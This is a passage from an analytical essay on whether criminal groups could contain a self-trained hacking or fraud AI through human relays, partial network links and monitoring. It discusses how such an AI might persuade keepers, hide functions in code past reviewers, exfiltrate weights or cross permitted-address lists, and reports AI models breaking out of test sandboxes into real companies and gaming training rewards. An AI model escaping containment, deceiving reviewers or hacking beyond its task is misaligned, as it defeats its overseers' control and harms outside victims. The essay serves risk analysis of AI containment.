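| 2022 | 84 minutes |
| 2023 | 62 minutes |
| 2024 | 48 minutes |
| 2025 | 29 minutes |

CrowdStrike reported in February 2026 that attackers in one 2025 intrusion began copying data within four minutes of getting in. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described criminals who went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes.

A relay could carry at most 29 commands in the average breakout time. That might be enough for an AI that chose its commands well, because moving to a second machine can take only a few commands if the intruder already has a working password. But the relay would be too slow to match the fastest human criminals, whose record is 27 seconds. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said in September that even this record was "human speed with better tools". The company is moving away from measuring breakout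 time because AI agents go so quickly from first access to the next step.

Criminals have also been removing people from the hand-off between groups. In some attacks, one group breaks in and then hands its access to a second, which may demand a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that, in Mandiant's investigations, the median time between the first access and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so people don't have to arrange a transfer within those 22 seconds.

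Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this kind of hand-off appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. A human relay would still undo the time savings in those attacks. Criminals saved eight hours by eliminating one wait for a person, and an air-gapped AI would have to wait for a person at every step.

Whether the delay ruins an attack depends on how quickly defenders respond. ReliaQuest, which sells automated security services, said its customers contained intrusions in an average of four minutes with AI and automation, compared with 16 hours when they responded manually, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026).

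In September 2026, AI agents carried out most of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit. The institute reported that it detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to mount a first response and needed another nine hours to contain the intruders. The table compares how many actions a relay and a connected AI could complete in such periods, assuming that the relay takes one minute per trip and the AI runs 1,500 commands an hour.

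| Period | Length | Relayed actions in one chain | Actions by a connected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated containment, ReliaQuest | 4 minutes | 4 | 100 |
| Detection at the Dutch institute | 19 minutes | 19 | 475 |
| Containment by hand, ReliaQuest | 16 hours | 960 | 24,000 |
| Containment at the Dutch institute | About 28 hours | About 1,700 | About 42,000 |
| Median time intruders were present, Mandiant | 14 days | About 20,000 | About 500,000 |

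Four commands are very unlikely to be enough for a serious attack, but nearly a thousand may be plenty, since Amazon's decoy logged only 94 events in a complete attack. A relay could therefore still succeed against an organisation that detects intruders slowly or waits for its staff to act.

Fewer organisations will probably be that slow in future. Fast, internet-connected AI attackers give defenders a reason to automate, which also leaves less time for attackers who have to carry their AI's output across the gap. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

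Spies can usually work more slowly than thieves. In Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases, intruders were present for a median of 122 days. Someone who carried only ten commands a day would complete 1,220 in that time, with about 20 hours of work. Careful spies already wait at times to avoid attracting attention, so some of the relay's delay would overlap with that waiting. A human relay could therefore support some intrusions, but not the kinds that usually make money quickly.

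Attackers also have enough time for a few trips while preparing an intrusion. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks CrowdStrike saw on flaws with a published demonstration exploit came within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication. A person can carry the demonstration to an offline AI and bring back a working exploit well within that time.

### Carrying more on each trip

A group can reduce the delay by having the AI prepare several actions at once, which works best when the actions are independent. For example, to check 1,000 computers for the same flaw, a relay can take one list out and bring one file of results back instead of making 1,000 trips.

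People might have been able to carry some of the actions in the Hugging Face intrusion together in this way. Investigators grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. If each cluster had needed only one trip, the carrying would have taken about 105 hours instead of 290. This is optimistic, because the investigators formed the clusters afterwards, when they could see the whole attack. An AI in the middle of the attack could not have predicted which actions it would need next.

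When actions depend on one another, the AI can write a script that handles different results. If each step has five possible results, a three-step script has to cover 125 sequences, which an AI could manage easily. A ten-step intrusion would then take four trips instead of ten. The number of sequences grows too quickly for one script to cover all ten steps, so a group can make fewer trips this way but usually not just one.

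A script must also act without the AI's guidance until the next trip. Columbus describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which security controls blocked an AI agent's first attempt. The agent switched tactics 29 seconds later and went through a database to reach the domain controller, the server that manages the network's logins. Within another 17 minutes, it extracted five scrambled passwords from that server. A script could have made the same switch only if its author had foreseen the block. Otherwise it would have stopped, or kept repeating an action that might alert the defenders.

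Preparation works well for the criminals who install each other's malware in advance, because the first group already knows which tools the second will want and doesn't need to make a new decision. An AI could similarly prepare for the predictable parts of an intrusion, such as installing a backdoor, and use relay trips only for the decisions it could not predict.

A criminal group could also leave unexpected problems to a weaker model that is already online. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a password-stealing program that looks for AI tools on the victim's computer and uses them to search for files. Such an attack could be nearly as fast as a fully connected one, but the group's own AI would have no part in decisions made during the attack, which may be the decisions it was most worth training for.

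### Adding more people

Extra relays reduce the time spent on independent tasks. With p people, an operation takes at least N × relay time / p and at least D × (machine time + relay time). Hiring more people lowers the first limit but not the second. A chain of 2,000 dependent steps at one minute each takes more than 33 hours, however many relays the group has.

An intrusion also becomes harder to manage as more relays join. Each person has to run commands on the right system and return the right output, sometimes while a colleague is changing something on the same network. If someone mixes up two results, the AI may plan its next steps for a machine it hasn't reached.

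Conversations with fraud victims are much easier to divide among relays. What one victim writes doesn't affect what the AI should say to another, so each relay can handle a separate set of victims. A relay who mixes up two conversations may lose both victims, but the rest of the operation continues.

Carrying messages across the gap also need not slow fraud down. The AI agent in Gressel and colleagues' trial and the accounts in the Reddit experiment waited minutes before replying, so a one-minute trip could fit within the pause.

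At 40 exchanges a day, the middle of the range in the conversations Gressel and colleagues generated, a relay would spend 40 minutes a day carrying one victim's messages. A relay working 12 hours a day could handle about 18 victims, and a thousand relays could handle about 18,000. Real numbers would be lower, because this calculation doesn't account for breaks or for several victims writing at once.

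### Labour in scam compounds

Criminal groups already control workforces of this size. OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN's human rights office, cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in online scam operations across South-East Asia. Survivors described single compounds with many thousands of workers, and some with tens of thousands. A 2023 estimate was at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*. The two estimates cover different areas, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean growth.

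The numbers are uncertain for other reasons too. The UN researchers interviewed 19 survivors but took the workforce estimate from other sources. They say detailed data are hard to obtain, partly because officials often don't properly screen the people they release.

Recruiters deceived most of these workers about the job or its conditions, and many compounds hold them behind guarded walls. Survivors told the UN about torture, confiscated passports and unpaid wages. Mishra (2026), in *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres*, reports working days of up to 19 hours and punishments for missing targets.

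Because the workers are coerced, a compound's operators pay little or nothing for an extra hour of carrying messages, whereas a legitimate company would have to weigh a relay's wage against the value of the AI's reply. One estimate values the scam industry in the Mekong region alone at more than $43.8 billion a year. Dividing that by 300,000 workers gives about $146,000 each, although the workforce figure covers a wider region than the revenue.

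The division of work would also suit relays. Mishra describes separate units for finding victims, writing scripts and moving money. A compound could replace the scriptwriting unit with an offline AI and keep the people who type messages, since many of them already paste in replies from ChatGPT.

Such a compound would still lose something by keeping the AI offline. A connected AI could write to thousands of victims without relays, and the operators would need to house, guard and feed fewer people. With relays, the number of victims would still depend on the number of workers, so the main benefit would be better conversations. Gressel and colleagues' small trial suggests this benefit could be substantial.

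These workers could not speed up a single chain of commands in a network intrusion, because each step depends on the one before it. Even if a group assigned all 300,000 workers to the chain, 100 steps at one minute each would still take at least 100 minutes.

The advantage is also limited to written fraud. Voice phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone by phone, began 11% of intrusions in Mandiant's investigations for 2025, compared with 6% for email. CrowdStrike reported that intrusions using voice phishing doubled in the first half of 2026. Live calls leave no time for a person to relay the AI's output, so this shift favours human callers and AI connected to the internet.

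## Does a human relay keep the AI contained?

A group accepts the delay of a human relay to protect itself. But the relay protects the group only if the person carrying the AI's output can recognise what is dangerous and is willing to leave it behind.

### The "Alice" argument

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its operators hope to get a revolutionary technology. If Alice could understand every step, human engineers could probably have developed it without the AI, so she will almost certainly have to do things she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI can then act in the physical world through Alice.

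Alice can be loyal and skeptical, obey every security rule, refuse to connect the AI to anything, and still build a device whose full purpose only the AI knows. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that a clever enough AI could talk even a very suspicious keeper into doing what it wants. They say people often mistake this argument for that claim, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

How closely a criminal relay resembles Alice depends on the task. A skilled hacker who carries a familiar command to another machine is taking advice that they can reject, but someone who runs a long program they couldn't have written is acting on decisions that only the AI has examined.

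A human relay could therefore fail to prevent harm if the output does more than the operator knows, or if the AI influences the operator's decisions. Checking the output helps with hidden functions, but it is little use once the AI has won over the person checking it.

### What a criminal group could check

Some kinds of output are much easier to check than others:

| What the relay carries | What a person can check | What a person could miss |
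|---|---|---|
| A message to a fraud victim | Every word | Where the conversation is leading |
| A single command | What the command normally does | Its effect in combination with later commands |
| An exploit or other program | Whether it does the job | Whether it also does something else |
| A plan or piece of advice | Whether each step seems sensible | Why the AI prefers this plan to another |

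Malware is especially hard to review because attackers often want it to be difficult to understand. The malware used against Ukrainian organisations, for example, contained harmless padding that also made it harder for the attackers themselves to review.

Some criminals do little to check the code an AI writes for them. One example is the developer of TuxBot, a botnet, which is a network of hijacked devices that its owner can order to flood a website with traffic. In a July 2026 analysis of TuxBot's source code, Unit 42 found that the developer had used a language model to write much of the program and had left the model's reasoning in the finished files. One comment contained reasoning about what to do if "the user" insisted on including every exploit. About 60 files also began with the same warning that the code was only for education and authorised security research.

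The leftover comments did no harm, but other oversights did. The code for protecting passwords labelled its results as Argon2id, a standard method, but used a different one. Three of the four groups of exploits didn't work. The program listed 78 types of attack, but 47 of them started the same one, so an operator could select one kind of flood and launch another.

The developer had tested the program, and Unit 42 found 254 automated reports on its attacks. But these tests measured things like traffic volume, and an attack of the wrong type can still send plenty of traffic. Unit 42 said a manual review would have caught the errors immediately.

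Unit 42 had recovered a development version, about 70% of which worked, and saw signs that the operator had a newer one. Its researchers repaired several features with a few requests to a language model, so the developer may have done the same. The errors were also accidents that made TuxBot worse, which gave the developer a reason to look for them. An AI that deliberately hid an extra function could leave everything the developer wanted working, giving the developer less reason to look.

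### How well people review AI-written code

Criminals rarely let researchers watch them work, so most of the evidence comes from legitimate programmers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to popular projects on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing just 16%. Most of the reviews involved only other AI agents.

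Programmers may not review much code, whoever wrote it. In projects with changes from both people and AI, people helped review about 30% of all AI changes and 31% of all human changes. But about a quarter of the human comments on AI changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with less than 2% for human changes. The study didn't measure how many flaws people caught, and some programmers may have read the code without leaving a record.

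People seem to pay less attention as they automate more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes about 8 percentage points less often than other changes. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor produced. But among highly automated contributors, classed as "fleet operators", the review rate was below 30%, compared with about 80% for changes without AI.

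A human relay carries commands as well as code, and someone who reviews the code carefully may still approve commands with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers who used AI agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also approved more actions without close review.

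Interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) suggest that checking is so tiring because agents write a great deal of code, and developers found it slower to read than their own. They also had to reread all of it when they asked for a fix, in case the agent had changed something elsewhere.

Inexperience makes this worse. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains from AI and the most difficulty reviewing its work. A criminal who needs an AI because he can't write exploits has the same difficulty reviewing the ones it writes.

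Light review doesn't always let more ordinary mistakes through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked changes at a company that had told its programmers to double their output. Programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to fix a bug within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers call this result suggestive because they couldn't tell whether a fix was to the same code. It is reassuring about accidental bugs, which people tend to notice when something stops working, but less so about functions an AI has hidden.

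A group could check the AI's work with a second AI, perhaps a downloaded model that many other people have tested. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a researcher had one model plant errors in AI-generated work. The combined reviews from several models found 56.7% of the errors.

If a group had a 57% chance of catching each hidden function, independent of the others, it would catch at least one of five about 98% of the time but all five only 6% of the time. The group would therefore probably catch an AI that often hid functions, and could stop using it. But it would miss a single hidden function in an important program about 43% of the time. A capable AI that designed its code to get past reviewers might succeed more often.

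### The AI-box games

There is much less evidence that an AI could persuade someone to release it. The first came from a game Yudkowsky invented in 2002, after people told him they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them to let it out. He played the AI and another person played its gatekeeper. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky paid the gatekeeper if the gatekeeper kept him "in the box". He won against Nathan Russell in March, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20.

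He later described three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. Mostly out of curiosity, people had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped playing. His record is three wins in five games, with both losses at the higher stakes. A keeper with a lot to lose may be harder to persuade, but five games are too few to tell.

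The rules forbid players to reveal anything except the result, because Yudkowsky didn't want people to read a transcript and decide that they would have resisted. So nobody outside the games can judge whether his arguments would work on a criminal or depended on the gatekeeper's interest in AI. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Another player, Tuxedage, reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper, and said that persuading gatekeepers was much easier than most people assume.

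The games also don't cover Alice's situation. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to free the AI. Accepting a blueprint for a machine that would obviously let a real AI escape doesn't count. The games therefore test persuasion, and a loss for the AI player doesn't show that the gatekeeper could safely have used anything the AI designed.

In other ways, the rules make the gatekeeper's job harder than it might be in practice. Gatekeepers must keep talking, can't consult a committee and have sole power to release the AI. A group could instead require two people to agree before releasing it, or bar the person who carries the files from talking to the AI.

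Yudkowsky mentions that a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a phone, but excludes this from the game. A scam compound that used trafficked workers as relays would face a similar risk. Many have good reason to betray their captors, and an AI that promised to help them get out might not need to be very persuasive.

### Experiments on persuasion

Researchers have measured AI persuasion more carefully, though mostly on questions of politics and money. In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions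 would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model. Judging by these figures, a group that let its AI write reports but never chat would remove about a third of the AI's persuasive effect. The researchers also trained a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A criminal group that trains its AI to manipulate fraud victims might also make it better at manipulating the people who run it.

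A keeper has to act before the AI can get out, so changing the keeper's opinions is only part of the problem. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with a total of 14,779 people. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

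The AI had its largest effect on signing among people who already supported the petition's cause. This may apply to criminals, because they already want the money that an AI connected to the internet could make. The AI would only have to encourage something they were already tempted to do, not change their values. But signing a petition takes little effort and carries almost no risk, so the result may not apply to a decision that could get someone killed.

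Watching for obvious manipulation may not help the keeper much. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies used tactics such as guilt or fear when the researchers told it to use them, and 8.8% did when they gave it a hidden goal but didn't ask for such tactics. Both versions changed people's views more than one-sided information cards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

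The effects varied by task. In the financial task, people who had talked to the AI were more likely to stake a small bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen. In the health task, the AI with only a hidden goal strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did. Results from India also differed from the other two countries' in nearly every comparison, so none of these numbers is a good estimate for a particular gang.

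### From one conversation to months

A shift in opinion after one conversation is weak evidence about a keeper who works with the AI for months. The participants were paid to talk, had little reason to resist and usually lost nothing by changing their minds. The effect also faded, with 36% to 42% of it remaining after a month in the largest study.

But the AI in these experiments had only a few minutes to persuade people. A self-trained AI could learn what its keeper wants and fears, and if one argument failed, it could try another weeks later. It could also earn trust by being right about other things.

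An average shift also doesn't measure the risk of rare lapses. Suppose five keepers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the rules on any given day. A short experiment would be very unlikely to detect such a small risk, but over six months the chance that at least one of them breaks the rules is about 59%.

Most research doesn't follow people for long enough to observe this. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes conversations with 770 Italian adults over four rounds, collected partly because earlier studies often measured opinions right after a single exposure. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Participants gradually felt closer to the AI, thought it more competent and became more willing to follow its advice. These changes were small, and the AI had no hidden goal.

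In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the rate at which people agreed with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over a month of conversations, while their independent thinking, as the researchers measured it, stayed at around 7%. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, but their positive and negative feelings about AI both weakened.

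If keepers change in the same way, the warning signs may be hard to see. A gang leader might look for someone who has grown fond of the AI and overlook someone who now carries whatever it produces without thinking about it. The second person seems the more likely danger, because someone can stop checking without deciding to betray anyone.

### What a relay still prevents

Even a careless relay makes it harder for the AI to copy itself onto the internet. If a relay types 1,000 commands a day, each 200 characters long, about 200 kilobytes leave the computer. At that rate, copying out a ten-gigabyte model would take 50,000 days, or 137 years. The group would also have to limit the size of files people move off the computer, because an ordinary memory stick can hold the whole model. Even if the AI couldn't copy out its weights, it could still send out a harmful program, but that program would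 have only the abilities the AI had built into it.

A relay also controls what the AI learns about the outside world. The AI can't see whether a hidden function worked unless somebody brings back evidence, and the group can delay or withhold the results. If something looks wrong, the group can stop carrying files, and the AI can then do nothing further from its own computer. Stopping early matters because programs already carried out may keep running.

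These limits are most useful against an AI of roughly human ability. Such an AI would probably need many steps to carry out its own ambitious plan, and would have to correct mistakes along the way. Each trip would give the group another chance to notice the plan. A skilled reviewer with enough time could also understand most of the AI's code, although human programmers sometimes hide things from one another. In the dialogue that introduces Yudkowsky's game, the sceptic of boxing concedes that it might work for an AI less intelligent than people.

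A far more capable AI could need fewer trips. If it could predict the outside world well enough, it might do as Stuxnet's makers did and put everything its plan needed into a single program. That program could be one its keepers had requested for another purpose. The delay would give them little protection, because they would see nothing suspicious until the program was already running elsewhere. They could ask the AI to explain its code, but they couldn't reliably tell whether the explanation was honest.

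Persuasion may not improve as quickly as technical skill. In the 2025 experiments, training a model with ten times as much computing power increased its effect on opinions by about 1.6 points, and the researchers note that there may be psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. A very capable AI might therefore be only slightly better than today's models at persuading a determined keeper. But even if Alice resisted persuasion, she would still be carrying designs she couldn't understand.

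The group may not notice when its AI becomes too capable for the relay to contain. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AI would keep learning as it works, members could still be carrying the same kinds of files months later but no longer be able to check the AI's work.

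## Would a partial connection resolve the conflict?

A human relay slows an attack, and the group still has to act on output it can't fully check. Some groups might therefore prefer a partial connection, meaning anything between an air gap and open internet access. For example, they could let the AI reach only a few addresses, or put it online for an hour a day. Whether this helps depends on whether the group is more worried about the weights getting out or about the AI acting on outside systems.

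### Protecting the weights and preventing action

If the weights get out, the AI can run on computers the group doesn't control, where the group can't switch it off. If the weights stay on the group's computers but the AI acts on outside systems, the group can still switch it off but can't undo what it has done.

Suppose the AI runs on a closed machine, and a cable that carries only text links it to a second machine that is online. The AI writes a command, and the second machine carries it out on the internet and returns the result. This gives the AI a live connection, but the group could limit the outgoing text to 300 kilobytes an hour, enough for 1,500 commands of 200 characters each. Even if the AI used every character to smuggle out its own weights, sending a ten-gigabyte model would take almost four years.

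This limit protects the weights well but hardly restrains the AI. A 200-character command can delete a database or send a payment. It can also make the second machine download a program thousands of times larger than the command, or start another AI model whose weights are already public. The AI could therefore leave a program or another model running outside without copying itself.

Conversely, even if an air-gapped AI never acts on anything outside, a member of the group can still take the weights out on a memory stick and run them online.

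AI companies used to concentrate on preventing theft. The security design that OpenAI presented in June 2024 was mainly meant to protect weights and algorithms, according to MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024). During tests in July 2026, OpenAI models reached the internet from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved (OpenAI, 2026). It could do this because it still controlled the weights, but that control hadn't stopped the model from acting inside another company's systems.

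### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | What it permits | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Text link to a connected machine | Attacks at nearly full speed | Almost all control over what the AI does outside |
| Link to a few permitted addresses | Live work on those addresses | Physical separation, and any target not on the list |
| One-way transfer in | Recent news, software fixes and stolen files | Direct use of the output, which people still have to carry |
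| One-way transfer out | Sending messages and programs without a relay | Feedback, and the chance to read the output first |
| Short connected periods | Live attacks while the link is open | Protection during those periods |
| Weaker model or fixed program sent out | Fast reactions while the powerful AI stays offline | The powerful AI's judgment during the attack |

A group can enforce one-way transfer with a data diode, a device that typically has only a light transmitter at one end of a cable and only a receiver at the other. A link that only carries data in would keep an isolated AI's information up to date. Outsiders could still plant text meant to influence the AI, but the AI couldn't answer them.

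OpenAI now gives its models something similar during training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages where models can practise browsing without accessing live sites. A criminal group could build a smaller version, but a saved login page can't show whether a stolen password still works.

An outward link has the opposite weakness. The AI could send out any program but wouldn't learn what the program did. This might suit a group that sends spam. It works poorly for most other crimes, because it removes the person who could have inspected the output and still doesn't give the AI the feedback it needs.

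Connecting the AI only for short periods offers less protection than it seems to. An agent finished its attack on Amazon's decoy in under 13 minutes, so an hour online is enough for some intrusions. It may also be long enough for the weights to leak, since a ten-gigabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. Between sessions, the group could read the logs and restore its machines to a clean state. But unless it also erased the AI's memory, the AI could spend weeks offline preparing for the next session.

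Leaving the live decisions to a weaker model is more promising. If the group puts a downloaded model online and has the powerful AI supply only exploits and a plan, the online model is less capable, which limits the harm it can do on its own initiative.

The powerful AI could still influence the weaker one. Someone in the group can read a page of instructions it writes, but if it trains the weaker model, its influence is spread through billions of numbers that nobody in the group can interpret. The arrangement is therefore safest when the weaker model comes from somewhere else and its instructions are short. A fixed program is more predictable than a model but can't handle situations it wasn't written for.

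### Why attacks undermine a list of permitted addresses

A list of permitted addresses works for a payroll computer that contacts the same bank every month. An intruder can't write a complete list in advance, because finding targets is part of the work. Vapor Panda, for example, targeted about 18 new organisations a day. A person could approve each new address, but the attack would have to wait while they found out whose it was. If software approved every address the AI requested, the list would no longer restrict anything.

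A list also controls only which machines the AI can contact directly. Once the AI has taken over a permitted machine, it can reach whatever that machine can reach, which may include the rest of the internet. This problem doesn't normally arise in business use, but an AI carrying out an attack contacts machines in order to take them over.

Even a very short list of permitted services can let an AI reach many people. If a fraud group permits only one messaging service, the AI can still write to anyone who uses it.

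Training an AI for hacking makes these problems worse because it rewards the AI for getting past login pages, firewalls and access rules, and the group's own list depends on the same kinds of software. The AI would have to learn to break through every barrier except its owners'. Teaching it that exception is an alignment problem, which the group had hoped to avoid by isolating the AI.

OpenAI found signs that its own training had accidentally encouraged this kind of behavior. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken, and some earned rewards for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program but exploited a flaw to access the original, copied the answer and received credit for completing the task.

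An AI may cross a barrier because something on the other side would help with its task, even if it doesn't want freedom. The models in the July incident crossed one to look for solutions to ExploitGym. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that they were "hyperfocused" on solving it and had worked out for themselves that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. An AI whose task is to steal money would have a similar reason to cross, since nearly everything useful for that task is outside the barrier.

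The best evidence about short lists comes from what OpenAI did next. The July test environment had no direct internet access, only a narrow permitted connection. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company then removed some connections from its training and testing environments but kept others for metrics, logging and authentication (checking the identity of users and programs). It had AI agents look for weaknesses in the remaining connections, and they found flaws in "almost every one of these services".

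These were routine administrative links that a company with skilled security staff had decided it needed. A criminal group would need links to the organisations it was attacking and would have fewer people to secure them.

### How OpenAI responded

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked its other research workloads one by one. In August, OpenAI said that securing these environments had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

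These measures didn't prevent another failure. On September 20, a research model in training used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Its current policy, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), is to train frontier models with no live internet access and have its strongest models constantly test the containment.

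IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI as now requiring the boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". That means it has to stop a skilled opponent that is already inside and can keep trying, while an ordinary network restriction may only have to stop accidents and known attacks.

According to an OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents discovered zero-days, ways out of virtual machines and ways for separated agents to communicate during testing. They found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. This is encouraging, but the test covered the barriers and the monitoring together. A group that copied the barriers without the monitoring would be less safe than the result suggests.

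OpenAI also built a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. An agent that issues 1,500 commands an hour would issue about 15 in that time.

Noticing the problem and deciding to act can take much longer. OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of concerning behavior, and the same agent could issue 750 commands in that time. People may also misjudge an alert. On June 27, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents under test, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. About a month before that, another OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission.

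### Do realistic tests need the internet?

Software companies have kept their sandboxes offline for a generation so that malware and other risky programs can't damage anything outside. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports that the industry began to reconsider after models from at least three companies broke into real organisations during tests. Some security specialists responded to these incidents by proposing more internet access for models under test.

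Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, argues for internet access because testers have to get a model "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to learn what it can do. The Next Web points out that Irregular has an interest in the outcome, because its own configuration mistakes had let models reach the internet. Federico Charosky, founder of the security company Quorum Cyber, says in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that companies are already testing these models on the internet, intentionally or not. But the fact that some models have been exposed by accident is a poor reason to allow more exposure.

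The AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in some of its tests. According to the email security company Paubox, models acted against real people or organisations 19 times, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attempts failed, but 8% is a high rate for something the testers hadn't asked for.

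In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called keeping models offline during tests a matter of "basic control measures". A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them. OpenAI says live access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which leaves room for exceptions.

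Lahav is right that simulations leave out things such as real users and defenders, but a live test gets its extra realism from people who never agreed to take part. It seems acceptable for a legitimate laboratory to get less precise measurements if that avoids involving people without their consent, especially while simulations are still improving.

A criminal group would also want to know whether its AI works against real defenders. The group is unlikely to build an elaborate simulation first, and it has no scruples about using a real victim. Its first realistic test would probably also be its first attack, so it would have to connect the AI to the internet before knowing how the AI behaves there.

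### What carries over to a small group

Simple mistakes are the containment failures most likely to recur in a criminal gang. Anthropic blamed three break-ins by its models on a misunderstanding with an outside company, which had left supposedly closed test environments connected to the internet. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the earliest was in April and that neither Anthropic nor the affected companies noticed for months. In one case, a model attacked a real company because it had the same name as the fictional target. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in environments that people had built. A gang with one part-time administrator could easily make the same mistakes and take even longer to find them.

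In the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the testers had relaxed the models' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. A criminal group would always run its AI without such safeguards, because it needs an AI that won't refuse to hack.

OpenAI's defences would be harder to copy. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* indicates how much computing power they might take. At 20%, a group with ten H100 chips would need two of them just for monitoring, and somebody would still have to respond to alerts at night. The group would also struggle to test its containment. Its own AI might be its best tester, but an AI trying to escape could report minor flaws and hide the one it could use to get out. A downloaded model would be easier to trust but might miss flaws that the stronger AI could find.

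A small group has the advantage of having far less to guard. At a large laboratory, thousands of researchers build, change and test training environments that need many different tools, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that air-gapping the company's data centres would mean stationing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the extra safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

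Disconnecting an AI from the internet is practical for a gang whose members live next door to their only AI computer. An OpenAI security engineer complained that nearly every post he wrote about sandboxes drew five to ten replies telling the company to disconnect its models. He took the replies as evidence that the public understood little about training at a laboratory.

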